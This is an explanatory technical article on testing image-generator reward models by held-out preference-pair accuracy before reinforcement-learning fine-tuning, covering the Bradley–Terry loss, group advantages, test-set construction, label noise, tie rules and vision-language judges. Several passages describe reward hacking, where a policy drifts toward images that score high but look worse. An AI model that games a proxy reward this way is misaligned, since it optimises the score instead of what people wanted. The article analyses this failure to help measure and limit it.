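# Validating a Reward Model by Held-Out Preference Accuracy Before Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Image Generators

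## How a reward model steers an image generator, and how its accuracy is checked

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on large collections of captioned images from the web. The trained generator can imitate those images well but still miscount objects, swap colours or ignore half of the prompt, so many developers add a further stage called reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. In this stage, the generator, now called the policy, makes images, and a second model, called the reward model, scores them. The reward model takes an image and its prompt and returns one number that predicts how much people would like the image. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring images become more likely.

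Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning depends on the reward model's scores, so developers usually test the reward model before they use it. They take pairs of images that people have already compared and count how often the model gives the higher score to the image people preferred. The test takes little compute because it doesn't require training the generator. The same test works for instruction-based image editing, where the reward model scores an edited picture against the instruction and the original.

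The usual order of work is this:

1. People compare images that generators made for the same prompt. Each comparison gives a preference pair: two images and a label for the preferred one.
2. Developers train a reward model on most of the pairs.
3. They test it on the held-out pairs, which they kept out of its training data.
4. They freeze the reward model, so that its parameters no longer change.
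5. They train the generator against the frozen model's score.

### From comparisons to a score

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, built an early general-purpose reward model for text-to-image generation from human rankings. Annotators were given prompts written by real users, with four to nine images for each. They rated the images for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of k images contains up to k(k−1)/2 pairs, so nine images without ties give 36. Two months of annotation produced 136,892 pairs for 8,878 prompts. Preference datasets have since grown. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare the output of competing generators.

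A pair only tells which image won. To get from wins to a numerical scale, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write it as follows, with $c$ for the prompt, $x_w$ for the preferred image, $x_l$ for the other one and $r$ for the reward model's score:

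$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change it. As a result, comparing images from the same prompt does not show whether a score of 2 for one prompt is better than a score of 1 for another.

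Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the pairwise loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)\big]$$

averaged over the training pairs. A pair that the model orders correctly by three points adds about 0.05 to the sum, and a pair that it orders wrongly by three points adds about 3.05. Confident mistakes are expensive.

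Researchers rarely build a reward model's network from scratch. Xu and colleagues started from BLIP, a network that relates images to text, and added a small output layer that returns the score. The model overfitted quickly, and they got the best results by leaving 70% of BLIP's transformer layers unchanged during training. Ban and colleagues added a single linear layer to a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters and trained for one pass over their data.

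### What pair accuracy counts

Pair accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred image has the higher score. For N pairs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_w^i,c^i) > r(x_l^i,c^i)\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Random guessing gives 50%. The loss depends on how far apart two scores are, but the accuracy depends only on which is larger, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

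How the developers hold out the pairs also matters. Xu and colleagues split their data by prompt and set aside 466 prompts with 6,399 pairs. If they had split by pair, one ranking could have supplied both training and test pairs, and many of the test images would have appeared in training. They chose test prompts labeled by annotators who agreed more often with the researchers, which probably makes the test labels more consistent than the training labels. They also averaged the result per prompt, so that a prompt with nine images does not count more than one with four.

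### Where the score enters the generator's training

Most current generators are diffusion models or closely related flow models. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that diffusion training adds noise to real images and teaches the network to remove it. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt, until a clean image remains.

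Reinforcement learning needs to know how probable the policy's choices were, so that it can make good ones more probable. For a finished image that probability is out of reach, because countless different denoising paths could have led to it. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by treating each denoising step as a separate decision:

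- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image.
- The policy is the network's distribution over that next image. With a standard sampler this is a simple Gaussian, and its probability is easy to compute exactly.
- The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the score of the finished image.

The direction in which to change the network's parameters $\theta$ is then

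$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0,c) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \Big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the finished image and $x_t$ is the image with t steps of noise left. The method generates an image, scores it, and makes each step that produced it more probable in proportion to the score. The formula uses only the numerical score and needs no access to the reward model's internals. Black and colleagues could therefore use the file size of the compressed image as the reward, and a developer can equally use a general vision-language model.

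Flow models needed one more change because they normally generate images deterministically. They learn a velocity, the direction in which a noisy image should move to become a clean one. Following it from the same starting noise always gives the same image, so the policy has no alternative actions to try. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added random noise to each step and corrected the velocity so that the images at every stage keep the same overall distribution as before. They also found that rough images were good enough to learn from, so they used 10 steps per image in training instead of the usual 40.

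Flow-GRPO does not use the raw score. For each prompt the policy makes a group of G images (24 in their experiments), and the method converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the image did than its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r(x_i,c) - \text{mean}\big(r(x_1,c),\dots,r(x_G,c)\big)}{\text{std}\big(r(x_1,c),\dots,r(x_G,c)\big)}$$

Training makes images with a positive advantage more probable and images with a negative advantage less probable, while a clipping rule limits the incentive for large changes in one update. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that every denoising step of an image gets the same advantage. If the reward model misjudges the finished image, the error affects the training of all ten steps.

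Subtracting the group mean also removes the arbitrary constant that the Bradley–Terry model leaves open for each prompt. Not all normalisation methods do this. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024), which used well over a million training prompts, normalised scores over each training batch instead. An image can then receive a positive advantage because its prompt tends to score high, and pair accuracy does not check comparisons across prompts.

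The last ingredient is a brake. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that follows it too far may produce images that score well and look bad, which is known as reward hacking. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Su and colleagues give the standard objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

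The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of images has moved from that of the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, normally the original generator, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The divergence between distributions of finished images is as hard to compute as the images' probabilities. In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) proved that it cannot exceed the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, and penalised that sum. In Flow-GRPO, the penalty at each step is the squared difference between the new and old velocities, multiplied by a known factor.

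### Four images for one prompt

Suppose a policy makes four images for the prompt "a red book and a yellow vase", and people rank them A, B, C, D from best to worst. Two reward models score the same images. The numbers are invented. The standard deviation divides by the group size G, as in the group advantage formula in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

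| Image | People's rank | Score, model 1 | Advantage, model 1 | Score, model 2 | Advantage, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | +0.2 | 1.5 | +1.4 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | +1.4 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| C | 3 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| D | 4 | 0.1 | −1.4 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Four images give six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Model 1 orders five of them correctly, so its pair accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. It gets AB wrong, scoring the preferred image, A, at 0.9 and B at 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give only a 35% chance that people prefer A to B, so this pair adds 1.04 to the loss, compared with 0.37 for the correctly ordered pair AD.

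Model 1's scores have a mean of 0.8, and their deviations from it are 0.1, 0.7, −0.1 and −0.7. The squared deviations average 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing each deviation by 0.5 gives the advantages in the fourth column.

Model 2 also has an accuracy of 83%, since its only mistake is on CD. In training, Model 1 would give B, the second-best image, an advantage seven times that of A. Model 2 would give nearly all of the positive advantage to A, the image people liked most, and its mistake would only affect which of the two poor images the policy avoids more strongly. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it weights all six pairs equally.

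Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes information about how far apart the scores are. If model 1's scores were a hundred times closer together, the advantages would be exactly the same. Four nearly equal images would still change the policy as much as four clearly different ones, and the direction of that change would depend on small random errors in the scores. Ban and colleagues subtract the group mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which gives such a group small advantages.

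### Why developers look at accuracy first

The habit is as old as the method. Fan and colleagues were among the first to fine-tune a text-to-image model by reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human judgements, and they had to pick a reward. The candidates were ImageReward and two older scores, CLIP and BLIP, which measure how well an image matches a text and had no training on human preferences. They chose ImageReward because it agreed with people more often, and they published the comparison:

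| Type of prompt | Prompts | Pairs | CLIP | BLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 38 | 804 | 82.46% | 77.36% | 86.06% |
| Count | 41 | 1,154 | 66.11% | 61.61% | 73.65% |
| Location | 29 | 691 | 80.60% | 78.14% | 79.73% |
| Composition | 295 | 13,228 | 70.98% | 70.98% | 79.65% |
| Complex user prompts | 466 | 6,399 | 54.83% | 57.79% | 65.13% |

ImageReward was the most accurate in every row except location, where CLIP was ahead by about six pairs out of 691. The pairs in the last row are ImageReward's own test set, so their labels come from the same annotation project as its training data, which may favour it over the other two models. The evidence for ImageReward is still good in the first four rows, which use feedback that Fan and colleagues collected themselves.

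A few months later, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Pinterest, also chose ImageReward for the same reason. They said it was better aligned with human judgements than the alternatives, and therefore better suited as a reward. Researchers still test a reward model before training with it. *DiT-Reward* (2026) first compares a new reward model with others on four sets of preference pairs, then uses it to train a generator with Flow-GRPO.

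A reward model that agrees with people more often may not work better as a reward, because the images it has to score change during reinforcement learning. A pre-trained generator made the images for the first four rows of Fan and colleagues' table. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the policy, and the reward model has to score the new images that the policy makes. Fan and colleagues considered this an advantage over training on a fixed set of images, because the policy can find better images than the original generator would produce. They also noted that the benefit depends on how well the reward model generalises.

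A held-out test uses a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand, and a mistake on one pair in a thousand lowers the result by only a tenth of a percentage point. Training, however, searches for images that score high. If a rare kind of image gets a far higher score than it should, training may end up favouring that kind of image, however few examples the test contained. In the *DiT-Reward* run, the policy's average score rose from −0.94 to 5.06. This score is the proxy reward, which training optimises, while the true reward is the human judgement it stands for. The two can diverge. When Ban and colleagues trained a generator on a preference score alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. Developers therefore need to know how well accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, measured before training, predicts the true reward afterwards.

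## What preference test sets measure and how accurate image reward models are

The best specialised reward models, which are trained on preference or scoring data to judge images, agree with people on between two thirds and seven eighths of held-out preference pairs. Much of that range comes from the choice of test set. HPSv3, a 2025 model that later work uses as its baseline, scores 66.8% on one set and 85.4% on another. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know who labelled the pairs, which generators made the images, and how the developers handled ties and disagreements.

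### How the main test sets were built

The ImageReward set of Xu and colleagues is the oldest still in regular use. Its images come from DiffusionDB, a public collection of output from Stable Diffusion, an early open generator. A data company recruited the annotators, and quality inspectors checked each annotation and sent invalid ones back.

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) instead collected choices from people who wanted the images for themselves. Users of a web app typed their own prompts, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a related photorealistic model, and early versions of Stable Diffusion XL. The test set has 500 pairs, each for a different prompt by a different user. These users knew what they meant by their prompts, which a hired annotator can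 only guess.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) built the HPDv2 test set in *Human Preference Score v2* to cover a wider range of generators. It has 400 prompts with images from nine generators, five of which supplied no training images, and adds a real photograph for 100 of the prompts. Ten annotators ranked each group of images, giving 15,300 pairs and 153,000 individual comparisons. Annotators had written instructions to prefer the more attractive and better-formed image even if the other one matched the prompt better. A reward model can therefore fail to penalize a missing object and still do well on HPDv2.

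*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) extended HPDv2 into HPDv3 by adding images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, high-quality photographs, and choices that users of the commercial generator Midjourney had made for themselves. To qualify, annotators had to match the judgement of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Except for the Midjourney choices, between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, with an agreement threshold of 90%.

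The newest of the five sets, HPDv3++, uses a single generator, Qwen-Image. Annotators saw six images per prompt and picked the best and the worst, once for how well the image followed the prompt and once for aesthetic quality (*HPSv3++*, 2026). When annotators could not tell the six apart on one criterion, the developers dropped the group for that criterion. The test split has 4,465 text-following pairs and 5,720 aesthetic pairs. Separating the two criteria is useful because a single overall vote mixes them. Ban and colleagues found that overall votes reflect aesthetics but are a poor guide to whether every requested object is present.

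### What the models score

Ma and colleagues compared most of the well-known reward models on four of these sets. The table adds two models from 2026, with their developers' published figures. MPS is a 2024 model that was trained on several separate aspects of preference, and CLIP is a baseline.

| Model | ImageReward set | Pick-a-Pic set | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
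| ImageReward (2023) | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore (2023) | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| MPS (2024) | 67.5% | 63.1% | 83.5% | 64.3% |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| DiT-Reward (2026) | 67.0% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 77.6% |
| HPSv3++ (2026) | 66.0% | 70.5% | not reported | 86.7% |

HPSv3++ also reaches 76.3% on GenAI-Bench, another preference benchmark, compared with 70.8% for HPSv3. On its own test set, HPSv3++ scores 79.1% for aesthetics and 88.1% for text-following.

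Progress has been very uneven across test sets. The best accuracy on HPDv3 rose by about 21 points between the 2023 models and HPSv3++, while the best accuracy on the ImageReward set rose by about two points in three years. Models also tend to do well on data from their own project. For example, PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic, scores 6.7 points higher than HPSv2 on Pick-a-Pic but 3.5 points lower on HPDv2.

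Two reward models with similar accuracy can also give high scores to quite different kinds of images. PickScore and HPSv2 are only 0.3 points apart on HPDv3. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used both to fine-tune models that fill in missing parts of a picture, and found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright light, busy compositions and vivid colours, while PickScore tends towards the opposite. Each model gets about a third of the HPDv3 pairs wrong, but the accuracy figures do not show whether they are the same pairs.

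### Why accuracy falls on newer images

Between HPDv2 and HPDv3, accuracy falls by 14.2 points for PickScore, 15.4 for ImageReward, 18.0 for HPSv2 and 19.2 for MPS. This is probably partly because these models learned from the output of older generators and do not carry over to newer ones, but the evidence suggests two other causes as well.

One reason accuracy is lower on newer test sets is that the pairs have become harder. Wu and colleagues broke their results down by pair of generators. For Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, two annotators agreed 93.1% of the time and HPSv2 was right on 98.8% of pairs. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, annotators agreed only 65.2% of the time and HPSv2's accuracy fell to 72.0%. HPDv2 contains many pairs in which one generator is much weaker, and a set built from strong modern generators has fewer. HPSv3's training data included images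 from HPDv3's generators, yet it scores 8.5 points lower on HPDv3 than on HPDv2. Noisy labels probably don't explain the gap, because Ma and colleagues were strict about annotator agreement.

The other cause is the reward model's network. Ma and colleagues trained several networks on the same data as HPSv3. A CLIP network reached 63.5% on HPDv3, slightly below HPSv2, which is also a CLIP network but was not trained on the newer images. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters reached 66.3%, and one with 7 billion reached 76.9%. So the newer training pairs did little to improve the small networks' accuracy. *DiT-Reward* reports a similar effect of size for reward models built from image generators, with accuracy rising from 71.5% at 2.5 billion parameters to 77.6% at 8.1 billion.

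An older reward model is likely to be less accurate on a new generator's images than its original paper reports, and retraining the same network on new pairs may not restore the reported accuracy.

### Judging images or recognising generators

Most pairs in HPDv2 and HPDv3 contain images from two different generators. In reinforcement learning, however, all the images compared for a prompt come from the same policy. A reward model might therefore do well on the test by recognising which generator made each image, an ability that would be useless in training.

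Suppose people prefer generator A's image to generator B's for 85% of prompts. A reward model that gives higher scores to any image with A's general look would reach 85% accuracy on these pairs, even if its scores ignored details such as hands or the text on signs. On pairs where both images come from A, its accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance. Its advantages in a training run would be close to random, because they also compare images from a single generator.

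Does this happen in practice? The ImageReward set gives a hint, since all its images come from Stable Diffusion, and accuracy there is low for every model. Its labels are also noisy, though, so the comparison isn't clean. The development of HPSv3++ gives better evidence, because its developers measured accuracy on both kinds of pair after each stage of training:

| Version | HPDv3, mostly different generators | HPDv3++ aesthetics, one generator | HPDv3++ text-following, one generator |
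|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 rebuilt on a newer network | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After training on labelled Qwen-Image pairs | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After the final stage | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

Training on human-labelled pairs from one generator raised text-following accuracy on that generator's images by 12.4 points, while accuracy on HPDv3 fell by 1.1 points. One kind of accuracy can therefore improve without the other, and a developer who checked only HPDv3 would have concluded that the new labels were worthless.

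The final stage added 10.2 points on HPDv3. It reused the aesthetic labels from HPDv3++ but no human labels for images from different generators. The developers generated images for about 12,000 prompts with three generators of different strength and trained the reward model to rank the results across generators. They also added a small network, the capability encoder, to estimate from the images how capable their generator is. After this training, the gain on cross-generator pairs looks a lot like the result of learning which generators are good.

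Two of the developers' results are evidence that this is not the full explanation. Text-following accuracy on HPDv3++, where both images always come from Qwen-Image, also rose by 8.3 points in this stage. And when the developers first trained the capability encoder to identify the source generator and then froze it, HPDv3 accuracy reached only 77.8%. It would help to test a simple baseline on HPDv3 that always prefers the image from the generator with the better overall record. If that baseline scored close to 80%, most of the published figures would look much less impressive.

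Pairs of images from the same generator are closer to actual use, but the HPDv3++ pairs are easier than the comparisons a reward model has to make during fine-tuning, because they pair the best of six images with the worst. If quality within a prompt follows a normal distribution, the best and worst of six differ by 2.5 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for two randomly chosen images. Flow-GRPO also uses the scores of the images between the best and worst.

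### Removing pairs that automated judges dispute

HPSv3++ also cleaned its labels automatically. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general vision-language model, and the existing HPSv3 each judged every annotated pair, and HPSv3++ discarded the pair if both contradicted the annotator. Together with the removal of faulty prompts and duplicates, this cut the text-following pairs from about 145,000 to 95,000 and the aesthetic pairs from about 164,000 to 117,000. The test pairs come from this filtered set.

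There is a good case for doing this with training data, because annotators make mistakes, and a pair on which two different models both disagree with a single annotator is a reasonable place to look for them. Requiring both models to disagree also protects correct labels that only one model gets wrong.

The rule is much harder to defend for test data, because it deletes some of the reward model's mistakes along with the annotators'. Suppose HPSv3 agrees with the annotators on 700 of 1,000 pairs, and both judges disagree with the annotators on 150 of the other 300. Deleting those 150 pairs raises HPSv3's accuracy from 70% to 82% (700 of 850), although the model hasn't changed. An unrelated model that also starts at 70%, but whose mistakes are spread evenly over all the pairs, would stay at 70%.

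The same reasoning gives a rough idea of the effect on HPDv3++. HPSv3 scores 73.3% on the dataset's text-following pairs, but by definition it contradicted the label on every pair that the two judges removed. If the judges removed half of the 50,000 missing pairs, HPSv3's accuracy on the labels before this step would have been about 58%. This is only an illustration, because the number of pairs they removed is not public.

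HPSv3++ started from a version of HPSv3, and its network belongs to the same Qwen3-VL family as the other judge. It probably makes some of the same errors as the two judges, so its scores of 79.1% and 88.1% are probably somewhat too high as well. The deleted pairs include cases where people saw a fault that both automated judges missed, and a policy could exploit such cases. It would be better to send the disputed pairs to several more people and keep the majority label.

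### How label noise lowers the measured figure

Wrong labels hide part of a reward model's ability. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, that a reward model finds it with probability $a$, and that the label records it with probability $q$. If their errors are independent, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a\,q + (1-a)(1-q)$$

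A model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, or 74%, when tested on labels that are right 80% of the time. A perfect model would score 80%. A one-point difference in true accuracy between two models shows up as a 0.6-point difference in their scores.

Independence is a strong assumption. The measured accuracy is 90% if all the model's errors fall on pairs where the label is also wrong, and 70% if none do. Errors are likely to coincide when the same annotators, with the same habits, labelled both the training and test pairs. This may partly explain why models do well on data from their own project.

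An 80% rate of correct labels is realistic for some of these sets. Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time, independently, agree with each other on 68% of pairs. The observed rates of agreement are in that region or above it:

- In Xu and colleagues' data, two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers agreed 71.2% of the time.
- Friends and colleagues of Kirstain and colleagues matched the choices of the app's users 68.0% of the time, with half credit for some ties.
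- On HPDv2, two annotators agreed 78.1% of the time, and one annotator agreed with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time.

Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2. The HPDv2 figure is far from the 78.1% that Wu and colleagues found, so it must measure something else, and it is safer not to compare it with the rates above.

HPSv2's 83.3% accuracy on HPDv2 is higher than the 78.1% agreement between two individuals but lower than the 85.0% agreement between an individual and the average. Wu and colleagues explain that the model learned from many annotators and so approximates their average taste. Any one person's ranking also reflects some personal taste. A reward model can therefore exceed the agreement between individuals without detecting anything in the images that people miss.

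Some disagreement reflects real differences in preference. If 60% of people prefer one image and 40% the other, no model can match more than 60% of their individual choices on that pair. Such splits are common when two images are about equally good. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on video reward models, notes that annotators then have to break the tie by personal taste, which adds noise to the labels.

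Collecting several opinions per image gives steadier labels but is expensive. *Z-Reward* (2026) also drops the highest and lowest score for each test image before combining the rest. Keeping only pairs with high agreement, as in HPDv3, raises the best score a model could reach, but it removes the close pairs. Most comparisons between images from the same policy in a training run are close, so accuracy on the cleanest labels is measured on pairs that are least typical of training.

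### How much of a difference is chance

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. For $n$ independent pairs and a measured accuracy $p$, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 pairs, the 95% margin of sampling error is 2.8 points either way. On the 500 pairs of the Pick-a-Pic test set, it is about 4 points. Kirstain and colleagues describe PickScore as superhuman because it scored 70.5% and their human experts scored 68.0%. A gap of 2.5 points on 500 pairs is weak evidence for that. The margin of ±0.142 they report for PickScore only reflects differences between three training runs, not the choice of test pairs.

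To compare two models tested on the same pairs, it is better to count only the pairs where exactly one model is right than to compare the models' separate margins of error. Suppose there are 120 such pairs out of 1,000, and the first model is right on 70 of them and the second on 50. The first model leads by 20 pairs, or 2 percentage points, but the margin of error on that lead is about 21 pairs, so the difference could be chance.

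Pairs that share a prompt add to the uncertainty because they are not independent. A reward model that handles a prompt badly may get most of that prompt's pairs wrong. The ImageReward set has 6,399 pairs, about 14 per prompt, and treating them as independent gives a margin of error of 1.2 points. If the correlation between outcomes within a prompt were 0.1, the set would carry as much information as about 2,800 independent pairs, and the margin would be 1.8 points. In the extreme case where the model gets each prompt's pairs all right or all wrong, the effective sample size is the number of prompts, 466, and the margin is 4.3 points. HPDv2 has about 38 pairs per prompt, so DiT-Reward's 0.2-point lead over HPSv3 on that set is very weak evidence that it is more accurate. A developer can account for the correlation by computing the margin from repeated resamples of whole prompts instead of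 single pairs.

None of these margins accounts for the bias from using a test set to develop the model. Wu and colleagues chose HPSv2's training settings by searching for the highest accuracy on the HPDv2 test set, so its 83.3% is not strictly a held-out result. The effect is probably small, since most of the nearby learning rates they tried gave between 82.9% and 83.2%.

### Three ways to count a tie

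Reward models that output a number with many decimals almost never give two images the same score. Models that grade in whole numbers often do, and their measured accuracy then depends heavily on how ties are counted. For example, a model that ties on 30% of pairs and is right on 80% of the rest would get 560 of 1,000 pairs right and 140 wrong, with 300 tied.

| Rule | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
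| A tie counts as a mistake | 560 / 1,000 | 56% |
| A tie counts as half | (560 + 150) / 1,000 | 71% |
| Ties are left out | 560 / 700 | 80% |

The best rule for scoring ties depends on the purpose, and for reinforcement learning, half credit seems about right. Two tied images get the same advantage, so the policy doesn't learn which is better, but that does less damage than learning the wrong order. Excluding ties inflates the accuracy of a model that ties on hard pairs. Whatever the rule, a published accuracy should come with the share of ties.

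Human labels can also be ties. HPDv3++ discards them, while *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark that covers images among other media, lets annotators mark two responses as equivalent. Kirstain and colleagues keep ties and give a model one point for matching the label, half a point if only the label or only the prediction is a tie, and nothing otherwise. A model predicts a tie when its preference for one image is below a threshold, which they tune for each model on separate validation pairs.

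Under this rule, chance is above 50%. Kirstain and colleagues report 56.8% for a random baseline, and the aesthetic predictor they tested scored the same. A model that always answered "tie" would also score 56.8% if 68 of the 500 labels were ties, because it would earn 68 full points and 432 half points. PickScore's 70.5% is therefore about 14 points above the random baseline, compared with about 20 if chance were 50%.

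The largest unexplained discrepancy in the accuracy table is for HPSv3 on the Pick-a-Pic set. Ma and colleagues report 72.8%, but the DiT-Reward team got 65.1% when they ran the released model under the official Pick-a-Pic rules. Different treatment of ties could account for only part of this 7.7-point gap. If there are 68 ties among the labels, a model that scores 65.1% under the official rule is right on roughly 67% of the pairs that have a winner, which is still well below 72.8%. Kirstain and colleagues later released a larger version of their dataset, so the two teams may have used different pairs. Nobody has published an explanation, and the gap is larger than most of the differences between models that researchers use this test set to measure.

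## General vision-language models as judges compared with specialised reward models

Instead of training a reward model, a developer can use a general vision-language model such as GPT-5 or Gemini to judge the images. The model receives the prompt, one or two images and written instructions, and outputs a grade or a choice without special training for the task. Both kinds of model can judge the same preference pairs, so their pair accuracy can be compared directly.

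*MJ-Bench* (Chen et al., 2024), an early comparison, tested judges on text-image alignment, safety, image quality and bias. GPT-4o did best on average, but small CLIP-style scoring models beat the open vision-language models of the time on alignment and image quality. General models have improved a great deal since then, and the open ones now perform much better than the CLIP-based models on hard prompts.

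### Both kinds of judge on MMRB2

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2), collected 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of four tasks, including text-to-image generation and image editing. The prompts test abilities such as text rendering, spatial relations and world knowledge, and the images come from recent generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. The pairs went through two filters:

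1. Nine general models judged every pair twice, once in each image order. If at least 90% of these 18 judgements agreed, the researchers dropped the pair as too easy.
2. Three professional annotators rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped pairs with widely differing ratings, no majority or an average near the midpoint, and kept about half.

Hu and colleagues also tested specialised models on these pairs. Among them was the model from *EditReward* (2025), which scores edited images.

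| Judge | Type | Text-to-image | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | general | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5 | general | 70.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general | 70.5% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | general | 65.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | general, open | 64.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | general | 60.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | general, open | 50.4% | 57.1% |
| HPSv3 | specialised | 60.2% | – |
| PickScore | specialised | 58.6% | – |
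| HPSv2 | specialised | 54.7% | – |
| ImageReward | specialised | 54.0% | – |
| EditReward | specialised | – | 67.2% |

EditReward's figure covers only edits with a single input image, where GPT-5 scores 74.3% and Qwen3-VL-32B scores 66.4%. Across all four tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scores between 74% and 80%, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score between 66% and 75%, and GPT-4o averages just under 60%.

Preference training helps. HPSv3 is about ten points more accurate on text-to-image pairs than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was trained from. But it only matches GPT-4o and is 14 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is again partly because many specialised models were trained on images from older generators.

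The annotators agreed on 95.3% of the text-to-image pairs and 96.3% of the editing pairs. The claim that people score above 90% comes from these figures. They are generous estimates, because the researchers had already removed the pairs on which the annotators disagreed most. Still, the remaining labels are consistent, so label noise explains little of the 25 points that Gemini 3 Pro loses.

The first filter also affects the ranking. Suppose one of the nine filtering models is right on 1,600 of 2,000 pairs, and the filter removes 600 easy pairs, of which the model had 570 right. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. A model outside the nine with the same initial accuracy, but with only 540 of the easy pairs right, falls to 76%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the nine and Gemini 3 Pro was not, so the filter may account for part of Gemini 3 Pro's lead. The specialised models were also outside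 the nine, and they still scored lower even though the filter probably helped them too.

MMRB2 also partly shows whether judges merely recognise the better generator, because 57.4% of its pairs contain two outputs of the same model. On the text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro is right on 79.7% of those from different generators and 70.4% of those from the same one. GPT-5 scores 75.6% and 66.8%, and Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open judge of early 2026, scores 71.0% and 59.1%. The same-generator figures are the relevant ones for reinforcement learning.

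### Specialised models that explain their scores

HPSv3 and its predecessors return only a score. Several newer specialised models first write an assessment, as a general model would, but they learn to write it from human preferences.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind. Preference datasets contain choices without reasons, so a larger general model, Qwen3-VL-32B, had to supply the reasons:

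1. The larger model, called the teacher, sees a pair together with the human choice. It writes a critique that justifies the choice and grades both images from 1 to 4 on faithfulness to the prompt, physical and visual quality, text rendering and, for edits, faithfulness to the original image.
2. The teacher then sees the pair and the critique without the human choice. If it can't work out which image people preferred, the researchers discard the critique. About 72% pass.
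3. The teacher grades each image by itself, with the critique as a hint. This turns pairwise examples into pointwise ones, in which the model scores a single image.
4. The small model learns to write both kinds of assessment without seeing the human choice or the hint.

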